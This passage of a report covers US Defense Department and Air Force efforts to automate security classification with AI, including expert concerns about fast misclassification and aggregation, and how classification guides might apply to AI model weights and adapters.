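The Air Force asked companies for ideas on August 28 and gave them a week to reply, according to IC News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI*. It wants the system to manage classification from start to finish under the executive order, its implementing regulations and any digital guides, so that forces can share data faster. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026), dated November 24, describes the goal as making a growing volume of classified material easier to manage.

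Josh Wallin, who studies AI at the Center for a New American Security, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce both over- and underclassification. Wallin also warned that an AI system could misclassify information faster than people do, and that someone might share a sensitive item before anyone noticed. This matters for model descendants because one guide entry can govern many files. Software that applies the adapter entry incorrectly could mismark every adapter it handles, rather than the single adapter a person would mismark.

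Wallin also worried about aggregation, because faster declassification could give an adversary more individually harmless items to combine. Software that cleared the student model's training answers one at a time would create the same risk.

Automating classification markings has proved difficult even for ordinary documents. Federal News Network's *Navy explores generative AI to automate security classification* quotes David Broyles of the Center for Naval Analyses as saying that a tool that suggests markings as people type "sounds easy in theory" but is "really hard". Guides are general and rely on people to apply them to particular cases, and Broyles said they tend to specify what needs protection without explaining why. The "Value" and "Damage" statements in the manual's format could supply some of that explanation if officials write them carefully.

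Software applying the guide to a weights file would have to rely on the lineage record, as a person does. It could check entries that refer to a hash, a training step or a list of sources, but not an entry such as "classified if it reveals intelligence methods." The manual already asks for machine-readable guides in spreadsheet form whose contents match the version people read.

The Pentagon did not immediately tell DefenseScoop which AI models the pilot would use. If developers train one of them on classified guides, officials will need an entry for that model too.
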